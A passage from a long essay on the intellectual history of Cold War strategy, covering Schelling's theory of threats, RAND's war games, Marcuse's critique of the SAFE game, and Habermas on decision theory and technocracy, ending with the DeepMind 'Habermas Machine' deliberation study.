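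In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated this as a general bargaining problem. A person who threatens to do something that would hurt him too wants the other side to believe him, but has no reason to carry out the threat once it has failed. He therefore has to change his situation beforehand so that he will have to act or will prefer to. He can stake his reputation, so that backing down would make all his later threats worthless. He can hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Or he can make it impossible to retreat, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop and leaves the other driver to avoid the crash. Stationing a few soldiers where they cannot escape works in a similar way, because an attack on them commits their government to fight.

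It can therefore help to have fewer options, or even to seem irrational. Schelling noted that a negotiator who plainly cannot make concessions may do better than one with full authority, and that children who do not listen are hard to threaten. Daniel Ellsberg, who also devised the urn paradox, gave a public lecture in 1959 on "The Political Uses of Madness". But the other side can also commit itself first or make itself impossible to reach. If both sides commit at once, they get the disaster that neither wanted. Philosophers later argued about whether a rational person can intend to carry out such a threat.

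A government that threatens nuclear war has trouble committing itself to the threat, because few people will believe it has given up the choice to back down. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his later illustration of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip and pull the other down. In a crisis, the slip might be a misread radar signal or an officer who fires without orders.

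Suppose B occupies a border town that A wants. Having the town is worth 20 units of utility to A and 10 to B, and not having it is worth 0 to either. War is worth −80 to A and −90 to B. If A threatens certain war and B refuses to leave, A does better to give up the town and get 0 than to fight and get −80, so B can stay. Suppose A instead sends troops to the edge of the town, which creates a 15 percent chance of a war that neither government can stop. Even if B is sure that A will give up afterwards, the expected utility of staying is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, so B does better to leave at once and get 0. If A expects B to leave afterwards, running the risk is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80 = 5 to A, so this threat is believable.

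B will accept up to a 10 percent risk of war to get the town and A will accept up to 20 percent, so any risk in between favors A if both know these limits. In a real crisis, B has a strong incentive to exaggerate its resolve, and A may respond by taking the same risk again. After four rounds at 15 percent each, the cumulative chance of war is about 48 percent.

Schelling observed in *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959) that randomness serves a different purpose in threats than in zero-sum games, where it keeps the opponent guessing. Someone making a threat wants the opponent to know the odds.

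In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) also examined how two rational governments might start a war that neither wants. Each may consider striking first because it fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground increase this fear, since they are useful only to the side that strikes first. Wohlstetter's concern with vulnerable bases was therefore also a concern that fear might lead a government to attack.

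### Kahn's scenarios and the Delphi method

Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, wanted officials to think in detail about how a nuclear war might start and end, and what would follow. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he tabulated possible outcomes, from 2 million American dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He thought leaders who regarded all of these as the end of the world would not try to bring about the less terrible ones.

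Kahn's escalation ladder, published in 1965 after he had left RAND, applied the same idea to the course of a crisis. It began with an "ostensible crisis" and passed through shows of force, conventional fighting and limited nuclear attacks to "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything. He marked thresholds between groups of rungs, such as the first use of nuclear weapons and the first attacks on cities, where he thought the two sides might stop and bargain. For this to work, each side has to recognize which rung the other is on. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) discusses a related objection from Carol Cohn, who studied American defense intellectuals in the 1980s. She argued that the theory of limited nuclear war assumes leaders will be calm, know exactly what has hit them and be able to choose a measured reply.

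Scenarios like Kahn's required estimates of things nobody had observed. Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method for such cases, to pool the judgments of experts. The experts answer separately so that no one can dominate the discussion. The organizers then share information about the answers and the reasoning behind them, and the experts may revise their estimates over several rounds.

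In an early trial in 1951, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds the range had narrowed to 167 to 360. Nobody could tell whether the later estimates were more accurate, because the experts may have learned from one another's reasons or may simply have disliked being far from the rest. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon used the method for long-range forecasts about science, automation, population, space, war and weapons.

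### Two Cold War games

Helmer also helped to design a game of international politics, which RAND's mathematicians played in 1954. The players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple economies that traded five commodities. They could form alliances, sabotage one another and fight. Helmer wanted experts to supply data for the model but not to use their intuition during play, and he compared a human player to "an analogue computer". The rules set fixed losses for hydrogen bomb attacks, and a country could lose half its capital and 30 percent of its population in the first attack on it.

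The mathematicians used these bombs freely. Emery reports that in one game the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and their colleagues made a rival game, also called the Cold War Game. Specialists played the governments of countries they knew. They could do anything a real government might plausibly do, and submitted their moves in writing to referees, who sometimes leaked them to the other teams. A separate group played "Nature" and introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The social scientists played four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and in the last round three senior diplomats joined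 them for a month. No one used a nuclear weapon. One participant, W. P. Davison, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions.

Emery argues that the second game's realism engaged the players' emotions and moral judgment, while the first game's abstraction let players ignore the dead. This is plausible, but the games differed in too many ways to prove it. Most of the social scientists' teams had instructions to act as they thought their governments would, and real governments were avoiding nuclear war. The referees could also reject unrealistic moves. Later evidence is mixed. Reid Pauly examined 26 similar games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. They usually explained their restraint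 in terms of deterrence, practicality or reputation, and rarely said that using the weapons would be wrong. Emery takes their silence as a sign that the language of strategy excluded morality, but the players may also have been giving their real reasons.

The social scientists' game spread because it was useful without being predictive. Helmer hoped to test strategies with his game, but this required good figures for political behavior, and the game produced no firm results. Goldhamer wanted players to argue about their decisions and learn from them, which required only knowledgeable people and time. One of the diplomats was so impressed that the State Department looked into using the game for training. Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield developed it further. The social scientists remained marginal at RAND, where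 the mathematicians moved toward computer gaming. RAND also produced the SAFE game, which Herbert Marcuse attacked in 1964.

Much of RAND's staff therefore did not fit the popular picture of unfeeling men calculating deaths, and neither did some of those who made the calculations. In December 1951, four RAND analysts began a secret study of the hydrogen bomb's effects, drawing circles of damage on maps. According to American Heritage, they estimated that 55 of the largest bombs would destroy the 50 biggest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Jim Lipp, who worked on the effects in Western Europe, nearly vomited and left the project after three weeks. Charles Hitch, an economist, shut himself in his study every evening when he came home.

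Their horror had little effect on RAND's advice. Hitch and the other two who stayed agreed that the United States had to build the bomb before the Soviet Union did, and their briefings helped win support for it. One of them, the political scientist Bernard Brodie, also concluded that bombing the Soviet Union had become a form of national suicide. Few of the officials who heard the briefings took this conclusion seriously.

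### How much strategy rested on game theory

American Heritage calls game theory "the perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War" because the Prisoner's Dilemma, with building weapons treated as defection, seemed to show that distrust was rational. The game gave people a clear way to describe the arms race, but that doesn't mean that anyone derived a policy from it or that the superpowers' real preferences matched its payoffs.

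People who worked on strategy at the time were more doubtful. Schelling wrote in 1960 that in international strategy "the promise of game theory is so far unfulfilled". He thought it had helped to clarify concepts but was too abstract for a problem like deterrence, and he blamed social scientists for treating it as a branch of mathematics. Wohlstetter said in 1991 that the idea of RAND scientists using game theory to reach authoritative decisions was "a vast exaggeration". He was defending his own reputation and RAND's, but the air-base study supports him. He and his colleagues considered how the Soviets would respond to each system, and suggested feints and random movements to hide which bases were in use. But they based their main conclusion on the costs of tankers and bases and on estimates of bomb damage. When Robert McNamara took over the Pentagon in 1961, he adopted cost comparisons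 of this kind for its budgets.

Schelling's own work owed more to game theory, though mostly to its simplest ideas. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defense minister. Strachey said the book had transformed his thinking with the idea that conflict and common interest can be inseparable parts of the same situation. Schelling had thought that idea was obvious, and had first tried to guess which of the book's sophisticated arguments was responsible.

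## Marcuse's reading of a RAND war game, 1964

Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) was a German philosopher who joined Horkheimer's institute in the early 1930s and stayed in the United States after Horkheimer and Adorno returned to Germany. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that advanced industrial society had absorbed the opposition it used to provoke. Art, religion and radical politics had once given people a standpoint for judging the way they lived. Now most people had a comfortable life to lose, and anyone who refused to go along looked neurotic. People could still choose between products, candidates and policies, but they could no longer imagine a different kind of society, so Marcuse called their thinking one-dimensional. Students for a Democratic Society added the book to its political education curriculum in 1966, according to Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong*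 (2021).

Marcuse thought people had grown used even to the risk of nuclear war, which had become part of the household, like the car. As an example, he cited "Better SAFE Than Sorry" at the end of his third chapter, a cheerful article about a war game from RAND's newsletter, *RANDom News*.

### How the game was played

SAFE stood for Strategy and Force Evaluation. Olaf Helmer and Thomas Brown described the game in a secret memorandum in 1962. Two teams, Blue for the United States and Red for the Soviet Union, sat around maps in separate rooms in RAND's basement. A team might include a physicist, an engineer and an economist, and some players came from the Air Force. The players spent the first day on a briefing and the 66 pages of rules.

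Each team then received a policy statement with an estimate of the world situation, some information about the other side's policy, the team's objectives and a budget comparable to a real defense budget. In the newsletter's example, Blue had to deter Red from attacking by keeping a force that could strike back, while Red had to build a stronger force than Blue. The teams bought weapons and equipment from menus on the wall, which listed about seventy items. At some point the Game Director, who also settled questions about the rules, started a war without warning to measure how effective the teams' forces were. Play then continued until the game reached 1972, and the two teams met over coffee and cake for a "post mortem".

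Marcuse quoted much of this and added sarcastic remarks. He concluded that in such a setting "the calculus takes care of conscience". A player who asks whether Blue's missiles would survive an attack gets an answer, and if it is good he can feel that he has acted responsibly. The policy statement settled the objective before he sat down, so he has no occasion to ask whether he should be planning to kill millions of people, and any failure of his counts as a mistake rather than a moral wrong.

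The newsletter was publicity, so its jokes are poor evidence of how RAND's analysts thought. But some of the language that offended Marcuse also appeared in their technical work. The article promised military planners "synthetic" experience without risk. A RAND paper, *Problems of force posture evaluation* (1961), discussed how to give decisionmakers "synthetic experience in central war", meaning all-out war between the superpowers. The paper put the methods for computing deaths and injuries in an appendix.

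Marcuse could not have seen the secret studies that used the game. *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch and colleagues, 1963), since declassified, mentions six documented cases. The American objective varied from a force that could only punish an attacker to one capable of a "splendid" first strike, which would destroy most of the enemy's weapons before he could use them. Budgets ran from well below current spending to about three times as much. The analysts then estimated how the resulting forces would perform in wars starting at different times, as a rough check on whether each side had achieved its objective.

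RAND therefore did consider different ends, but it used the game to test how well each could be achieved, not which was worth having. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their own analysis. They wrote that it could not be used to choose between a secure ability to retaliate and an ability to reduce the damage the Soviets could inflict, partly because the choice depended on how much damage Americans and Russians would find tolerable. To Marcuse this would have been instrumental reason in a pure form. An analyst could answer that in a democracy elected officials should choose the ends.

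The newsletter admitted that negotiation was one real situation SAFE could not reproduce. Marcuse was grateful to hear it, because it put "the one hope that is left" beyond RAND's reach. He was right about SAFE, but he treated it as typical of RAND's games when it was the kind that left least room for conscience. Players in the mathematicians' Cold War Game had negotiated contracts, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts, and the social scientists' game consisted largely of diplomacy. In one round the Soviet team adopted a peaceful foreign policy while it modernized its forces. This divided the NATO players, who began to doubt their whole plan for a war in Europe and to worry about how many people it would kill. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran games on the same model, 65 percent of 77 participants reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement.

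### RAND's own verdict

Brown returned to the game thirteen years later with another RAND analyst. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compared the forces that players had built in six games in 1962 with the forces that the United States and the Soviet Union actually built over the decade. They gave four main reasons for the differences:

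- Governments changed their policies in ways the game had not foreseen.
- So did technology.
- The menu offered too few choices.
- Players developed new weapons and scrapped old ones unrealistically fast, ignoring normal delays and the secondary uses that governments find for aging equipment.

Brown and Paxson pointed out that RAND had used SAFE for orientation, not forecasting. This defense is fair up to a point. In *Gaming*, a RAND paper on the whole field, Brewer (1974) argued that the standard for judging a game depends on its purpose, so a teaching game should not be held to the standard of a scientific experiment. But a game can teach something false, for example that the only choices are the ones on the wall.

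Marcuse's objection would stand even if every forecast had come true, because he had not claimed that the game would predict badly. Two of the four reasons still support him. The teams received their policy from the Director and bought from a fixed menu, so the game ruled out changes that governments later made. Marcuse had written about consumers that freedom depends less on the number of choices than on "what can be chosen". Similarly, a longer list of weapons would not have allowed Blue and Red to agree to buy fewer. Brown and Paxson, however, saw a fault in the design and suggested an improved, partly automated game.

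The delays count against Marcuse's picture of a society in which administration was becoming ever more rational and total. SAFE deliberately left out bureaucratic maneuvering to show only the rational consequences of a policy and a budget. Real defense ministries were slower and more attached to their old equipment than Marcuse's picture would suggest.

### Operationalism

Marcuse connected the narrowing of thought to the physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine about the meaning of words. Bridgman argued that we know what length means when we can measure the length of any object, and that a concept is therefore "nothing more than a set of operations". The rule is useful in physics because it exposes words that nobody has connected to an observation. Marcuse objected to making it a general habit of thought, as Bridgman had recommended. Social scientists who adopt this habit replace words such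 as "freedom" or "exploitation" with descriptions of particular behavior and leave out whatever does not fit.

Marcuse's main example came from the Hawthorne works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers interviewed thousands of employees in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Workers said things like "the washrooms are unsanitary" or "wages are too low". The researchers found such complaints too vague to check, so they looked for the particular facts behind them. One man, whom they called B, said the piece rates on his job were too low. He explained that his wife was in the hospital and he was worried about the doctor's bills. The researchers concluded that his real complaint was that his present earnings did not cover his present debts.

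Marcuse did not dispute that this was true of B, but he argued that the translation had changed the subject. "Wages are too low" is about everyone who does that work and raises the question of who sets wages and why, whereas "B cannot pay his doctor" is about one man in a bad month, whom the company can help with a loan or a sympathetic talk. The complaint then disappears, even if wages are too low. The researchers never argued against B's criticism of the company, because their method left no way to express it.

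This is a good argument against the Hawthorne translation, but less clearly one against measurement. Comparing piece rates across the factory with the local cost of rent, food and medical care is also a set of operations, and it might have shown that B's complaint was true of everybody. The researchers chose instead to look for causes in B's private life, where their employer preferred to find them. Marcuse's defenders can reply that the survey still needs a standard for "too low", such as what a family ought to be able to afford, and that no measurement supplies one. That reply counts against Bridgman's "nothing more", but not against measurement itself.

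SAFE has the same weakness as the Hawthorne interviews. Blue's objective was to make Red unwilling to attack, but the Game Director started the war whatever Red's players wanted. The game could measure whether Blue's force survived and could strike back, but not Red's unwillingness to attack, which distinguishes deterrence from merely having weapons. Some people at RAND had similar doubts about numbers. Paul Kecskemeti, one of its social scientists, insisted that even the most quantified social science starts from data that somebody has had to interpret.

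### Efficient steps and a disastrous whole

Marcuse used the phrase "the rational character of its irrationality" to describe a civilization whose separate activities make sense while the whole does not. Arms spending creates jobs and supports a high standard of living, so workers, companies and politicians all have good reasons to want it to continue, even though together they maintain a system that may kill them.

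In a footnote, Marcuse quoted a RAND study by Herman Kahn on civil defense. Kahn proposed research on how people had survived in places as crowded as a fallout shelter would be, such as concentration camps, packed freight cars, troopships and prisons. This research might save lives in a war, so it would be odd to object to it as shelter planning. Marcuse objected that people who plan this way have begun to treat the conditions of a concentration camp as something to prepare for. He told a similar story about two Christian ministers who disagreed in public about whether a man may keep his neighbor out of his bomb shelter, though both took the shelter for granted.

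A game in which the Director introduces the war can show how many lives a defense would save, but not whether the defense makes war more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war in a given year is 1 percent and a war would kill 100 million people, so expected deaths are 1 million. A new defense would reduce the deaths in a war to 60 million. If we assume that the war happens, the defense saves 40 million lives and is worth buying. But if the other side sees it as preparation for a first strike, and its fear raises the chance of war to 2 percent, expected deaths rise to 1.2 million.

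An ordinary expected-value calculation exposes the mistake, however. RAND's own theorists could use the Prisoner's Dilemma and Schelling's work on surprise attack to describe at least part of what Marcuse called irrational, but these tools could not make an Air Force contractor ask the wider question.

RAND's analysts also had an argument about the arms race as a whole, which Marcuse did not answer. Hoffman and colleagues thought that American nuclear superiority had probably steadied recent crises. They admitted that the crises might have ended just as well without it, but knew of no evidence to prove this, and warned that giving up superiority was an experiment the country might be unable to reverse. The same warning applies to continuing the arms race for another decade. Still, Marcuse did not compare the dangers of the arms race with those of any alternative, which he needed to do to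 show that it was irrational.

Marcuse believed he was objecting to more than the use of a neutral technique, and he called the neutrality of technological reason "spurious". Habermas later disputed this view of technology. *One-Dimensional Man* supports Marcuse's claim unevenly, because he did not object to calculation in a better cause. He thought automation could free people from toil, and that central control of production might be acceptable if it served vital needs. His test for a society was whether it achieved "the optimal development of the individual" with its available resources, and he added that these resources "are calculable", so a planner could try to apply the test. His argument works best against people who substitute a calculation for the judgments it depends on, and Brewer reported much the same worry from inside RAND. He quoted a colleague, the statistician Ralph Strauch,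 who thought a crude model could be valuable in thoughtful hands, but that a less thoughtful analyst could apply the same model correctly and still reach misleading conclusions.

### MacIntyre's objection

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre published a short and hostile book on Marcuse in 1970. He complained that Marcuse made sweeping claims about modern society with very little evidence. The passage on SAFE is open to this charge, since it rests on one newsletter article.

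MacIntyre's more serious objection concerned Marcuse's distinction between true and false needs. Marcuse called a need false when powerful interests had implanted it and it helped to perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice", even if people enjoyed satisfying it. MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to tell others what they really needed. If society indoctrinates everyone as thoroughly as Marcuse claimed, it is hard to see how he escaped, and if he could escape, others presumably could too.

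Marcuse partly anticipated this. He wrote that no tribunal could justly decide which needs people should develop, and that individuals must ultimately answer for themselves. But he added that their answers would count as their own only when they were free to give them. He acknowledged the problem of how people who were not yet free could become so, but could not say how they would. His defenders can make the claim more modest by dropping the idea that only a few people see clearly. Most of us have given up some desire after learning where it came from, and we can ask whether others would do the same if they had better information and more say over their lives. This version is reasonable, but it no longer supports Marcuse's confidence about which needs people would give up.

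The objection weakens Marcuse's account of consumers much more than his account of nuclear weapons. To call someone's wish for a new car false, he has to overrule her. But he can use the preferences people already have, just as game theory does, to judge an arms race irrational if it ends in a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Marcuse in Washington

Marcuse had been a government analyst himself. He joined the Office of War Information in Washington at the end of 1942, and the next year he moved to the Research and Analysis Branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. There he worked with Franz Neumann and Otto Kirchheimer, two other exiles from Horkheimer's circle. They wrote reports on the Nazi state and on German opposition to it, and helped plan the removal of Nazis from public life after the war. The State Department took over the branch's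 work in 1945, and Marcuse stayed at the department until 1951.

Marcuse's career up to that point resembled that of Hans Speier, another German exile, who analyzed Nazi propaganda for the American government during the war. Speier then led the social scientists at RAND. Both men had applied a European education in history and society to the war effort, and neither had much use for mathematical models of politics. Marcuse could consistently help to defeat Hitler and refuse to help plan a nuclear war, so his service does not make his later criticism hypocritical. It also gave him inside knowledge of government research. In *One-Dimensional Man*, a few paragraphs before he turned to RAND, Marcuse remarked that the powers that had beaten fascism were now profiting from the work of Nazi scientists, generals and engineers.

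## Habermas on decision theory and government by experts, 1963–1971

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was Adorno's assistant in the 1950s and took over Horkheimer's chair in Frankfurt in 1964. He shared their worry about instrumental reason but thought they had given up too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he argued reason looks inseparable from domination only if we mistake instrumental rationality for the whole of rationality.

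Marcuse had attacked RAND using a newsletter article and a civil defense study. Habermas dealt with decision theory itself, drawing in part on Horst Rittel, who taught it along with operations research.

### Four stages of rationalization

Habermas made his argument in "Dogmatism, Reason, and Decision", a 1963 essay that became the seventh chapter of *Theory and Practice* (1973). He distinguished four stages by which science extends control over human affairs. A city's water supply can illustrate them.

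The first stage is technique. When people in a city are catching typhoid, chemists know that chlorine kills the bacteria and can tell the city what to do if it wants clean water. But they cannot work out from chemistry whether the city should spend its money on water or on schools.

The second stage is choice. Ozone also kills the bacteria, and the water tastes better, but it costs more. The city can now assign weights to cost, taste and safety, and use decision theory to find the best option for those weights. Habermas thought that these first two stages exclude values from argument. An expert can show that the city has chosen the wrong treatment for its weights, but he cannot use the theory to show that the weights are wrong.

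The third stage is strategy. A second city upstream draws on the same river, so each city has to plan for what the other might do. Habermas argued that holding out against the opponent then becomes a value in its own right, and the aims the players started with become secondary. The first city might build a larger reservoir than its people need, because its neighbor could build one first.

At the fourth stage, the planners hand the task over to a system that regulates itself. Its targets are general, such as stability and adaptability. If people want more water than the river can supply, the system might raise the price or run advertisements for shorter showers. The residents' wishes, which were an input at the second stage, are now something the system adjusts, like the pressure in the pipes. Habermas imagined the end point as a learning machine that steers all of society. He called this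 a negative utopia and did not think anyone was about to build it, but he feared that planners were beginning to see society in this way.

Habermas's account of the third stage fits a nuclear standoff better than it fits game theory, because players in game theory can value anything, including each other's welfare. His account of the second stage is better supported, since expected utility theory does take the agent's preferences as given.

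The philosopher Joseph Heath later questioned whether Habermas needed to oppose decision theory so sharply. His *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* proposes a broader theory of rational action, in which following a social norm is a distinct way of being rational.

### What Habermas took from Rittel

Rittel worked on cost forecasts and operations research for a machine manufacturer in Dortmund before teaching at the design school in Ulm. In 1960 he gave radio talks on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and asked whether planning and regulation had ended history. He moved to Berkeley in 1963.

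Habermas quoted at length from Rittel's essay on decision theory, published in German in 1963 and in English as *Reflections on the Scientific and Political Significance of Decision Theory* in 1969. Rittel observed that what people want depends on what they think is possible, and that what becomes possible depends on what they want. Their goals and utility functions therefore change along with the options. Because nobody can foresee these changes, he thought it hopeless to fix a long-term plan. He suggested asking how to build an organization that can cope with surprises, and which sets of values would leave it able to adapt.

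This gave Habermas his fourth stage and showed him that people in the field had already stopped treating preferences as fixed. He objected that Rittel's question encourages planners to choose values by whether they help the organization survive, when citizens should be debating whether those values are good.

Rittel himself came to a similar view. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, began with public protests against experts' programs, such as planners' choices of highway routes. They called the problems behind these disputes "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as those in chess or mathematics. A chess player knows what counts as checkmate, but someone trying to reduce urban poverty has no rule that tells her when she has finished. She also has to decide whether the trouble is low wages, poor schools or bad health, and each answer points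 to a different remedy. And she can't practice, because even the first attempt at a highway or a school reform changes people's lives.

Rittel and Webber concluded that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications, because a divided society has no undisputed public good to optimize. According to *Why Horst W. J. Rittel Matters*, Rittel thought that argument was perhaps the only way to tame a wicked problem and that this made design political. He later developed methods for recording the arguments in a planning process.

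### Decisionism and Popper

Decisionism is the view that ultimate values cannot be argued for and can only be chosen. Habermas found it even in the philosopher Karl Popper, who devoted much of his work to defending open criticism. Popper wanted citizens to test their laws and institutions as scientists test theories. But he admitted that he could not justify his commitment to reason by evidence or deduction, and he described it as a kind of faith.

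In *Can There Be an Emancipatory Rationality?*, Nielsen reconstructs Habermas's reply that Popper's rules for scientific discussion depend on ideas, such as a good theory, a satisfactory argument and a true consensus, that already contain judgments of value. Anyone who takes part in rational discussion has therefore accepted some values before making any supposed leap of faith. Habermas went further and identified reason with an interest in emancipation. Nielsen could not see why reason should be identical with any interest, and defended the more modest claim that a person who undermines his own freedom or understanding is, other things being equal, not acting rationally.

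Even the modest claim is a problem for decisionism. But it settles few disputes, because two people can value honest argument and still disagree about the highway.

### Schelsky's thesis and the three models

The sociologist Helmut Schelsky gave the technocracy thesis its best-known German form in 1961. He argued that modern states depend so heavily on technology that technical requirements increasingly determine what they do. The more accurate the experts' analysis becomes, the fewer choices politicians have, since any competent government with the same facts would have to choose the same course. Elections can continue, but voters have less and less to decide. Schelsky saw this as a description of where industrial society was heading. Honneth, in *The Critique of Power*, calls the thesis largely conservative.

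Habermas replied in "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", published in English in *Toward a Rational Society*. He compared three ways in which experts and politicians can work together. Suppose a mayor has to decide whether to build a motorway through an old neighborhood.

In the decisionist model, which Habermas took from Weber, a mayor might decide that commuters' time matters more than keeping a neighborhood together. Engineers then find the cheapest route for a road that serves her aim. Nobody can show that her priority is unreasonable, though voters can replace her at the next election.

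In the technocratic model, the engineers' traffic forecast shows a growing shortage of road space, and their program finds the route with the lowest total cost. The mayor signs the plan. If she refused, the engineers would say she was ignoring the facts.

In the pragmatistic model, which owes much to the American philosopher John Dewey, the aim can change during the discussion. The engineers report that the road would save each driver six minutes and destroy 400 homes. Residents ask whether commuters want a faster road or an easier way to get to work. The engineers then estimate the cost of a tram line, some drivers say they would use it, and the mayor now has a different problem to solve. Technical knowledge has changed what people want, which has in turn changed the techniques the engineers study.

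Habermas thought the technocratic model rested on two false assumptions. The first is that technical progress follows its own course, when governments and companies steer research by funding it, often for military purposes. The second is that people can settle questions about how to live by the same methods as questions about road capacity. The forecast in the example predicts how many cars will come if people keep their present habits, but the mayor can still ask whether the city should encourage those habits.

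Only the pragmatistic model requires public debate, because the experts and the mayor have to find out what citizens need and how citizens themselves understand those needs. Habermas admitted that the conditions for such debate were largely missing. Military secrecy kept much research from the public, specialists struggled to explain their work even to one another, and most citizens took little part in politics. Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, cites the historian Matthew Specter's finding that the atomic scientists who spoke out publicly about the bomb became Habermas's model of how scientists could challenge technocracy. In 1971 Habermas became co-director of a Max Planck Institute near Munich that had been founded largely because of the danger posed by the bomb.

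Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, tried to test the models by surveying the Swiss cantons about their policies to prevent alcohol abuse. Cantons where administrators dominated had broader and more suitable policies. Cantons where either scientists or politicians had great influence delivered more services. Overall, the best results came from administrators with strong ties to scientists. This gives some support to the defenders of expertise, but Switzerland has just 26 cantons, and Sager measured only the design of the policies and the services they provided. He also described the third model as cooperation between politicians and administrators, whereas Habermas cared most about whether the public could take part.

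### Work, interaction and the reply to Marcuse

For Marcuse's seventieth birthday in 1968, Habermas wrote *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* (1968), known in English as "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He agreed with Marcuse that governments now justified themselves by their ability to keep production growing. Once people accept this standard, the only complaint left to them is that someone has programmed society badly. But he thought Marcuse had failed to explain how a form of reasoning suited to machines could take over a whole way of life. To explain it, Habermas divided human action into two kinds:

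| | Work | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| What people follow | Technical rules and strategies | Norms that they share |
| What the rules rest on | Evidence and calculation | Mutual understanding and recognized obligations |
| What happens if they break them | They fail | Others blame or punish them |
| What counts as progress | More control | Freer communication |

A driver who brakes too late on ice slides into a ditch, whatever anyone thinks of her. If she parks in a space reserved for disabled people, she gets what she wanted but does wrong, because she breaks a norm that people in her society recognize. Habermas's category of work covers the first kind of mistake. He counted both the application of technical knowledge and the rational choice between options as work, so decision theory belongs in that category.

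Technocracy, in these terms, means treating interaction as if it were work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* links Habermas's criticism of technocracy to the authoritarian and technocratic structures in politics and higher education that student protesters were attacking. University administrators, for example, treat interaction as work when they consider only how to produce more graduates per professor, without asking students and teachers what the university is for.

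Habermas used the same distinction to answer Marcuse, who had suggested that a free society might develop a different science and technology, which would care for nature instead of dominating it. Modern technology could be one historical project among others, Habermas argued, only if we could conceive of an alternative, and he did not think we could. He drew on the conservative philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who saw the history of technology as a gradual transfer of human functions to machines. People first strengthened or replaced their arms and legs, then the body's energy, then the eyes and ears, and finally the brain. Habermas concluded that if technology develops out of the structure of work, it is a project that all human beings share and cannot give up as long as they have to work to live.

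Habermas allowed that we might treat animals, plants and even stones as partners. But he pointed out that this would be a form of interaction and would not replace what technology does for us. He also noticed that Marcuse was inconsistent, and quoted a passage in which Marcuse had written that a computer could serve a capitalist or a socialist government equally well.

The sociologist Ben Agger defended Marcuse in 1976, arguing that he was closer to Marx than Habermas was, and that by rejecting a new science Habermas had committed himself to mere political reform. A simpler objection is that Habermas treated technology as a single thing. A factory can buy machine tools that its workers program themselves, or tools that only managers can program. Both kinds cut metal using the same physics, but they distribute power differently. Marcuse did not need a new physics to make this point, so Habermas's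 argument against one does not answer it.

### Consensus, power and science

Habermas's alternative to decisionism depends on people being able to agree for good reasons. Under the conditions he later specified for genuine agreement, everyone affected could speak, nobody would use threats or deception, and only the better argument would carry weight. Habermas knew that no actual parliament or town meeting satisfies these conditions, and he used them as a standard for criticizing actual discussions.

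Nielsen doubted that Habermas's standard was definite enough to use. By any ordinary measure, he wrote, Marcuse and Henry Kissinger were both rational and well informed, yet people disagree about whether either was "emancipated" or "enlightened", and nobody knows a neutral way to settle it. Nielsen hoped that better information and calmer conditions would produce agreement, but he thought Habermas had not shown that they would. Lyotard later attacked the goal of consensus itself.

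Honneth, who later succeeded Habermas in Frankfurt, objected that dividing society into work and interaction may lead us to imagine organizations without norms and conversations without power. Offices depend on loyalty and unwritten rules, and a family can discuss a decision politely while one person controls the money. Likewise, the residents in the motorway example might agree to the tram because the mayor's staff wrote the agenda.

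Voskuhl adds that Habermas's picture of modern science was at least two generations out of date in 1968. He had little contact with the historians, philosophers and sociologists who were then studying how scientists actually work. This weakens his claim that science has one basic aim, technical control. His criticism of decision theory is less affected, because it concerns what the theory leaves out and does not depend on how laboratories work.

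### The Habermas Machine

Writers on AI have mostly borrowed Habermas's account of discussion. In *Managing Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler argue that companies often cannot fully explain complex algorithms that keep changing. They propose that companies assess such systems in a continuing discussion with the people affected, with rules drawn partly from Habermas. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* comes close to the pragmatistic model when it recommends that an AI system's stakeholders negotiate the standards it should follow.

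Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to automate part of the discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select one. Arrow's theorem implies that no such rule can be ideal. The members then criticized the statement, and the system revised it in response.

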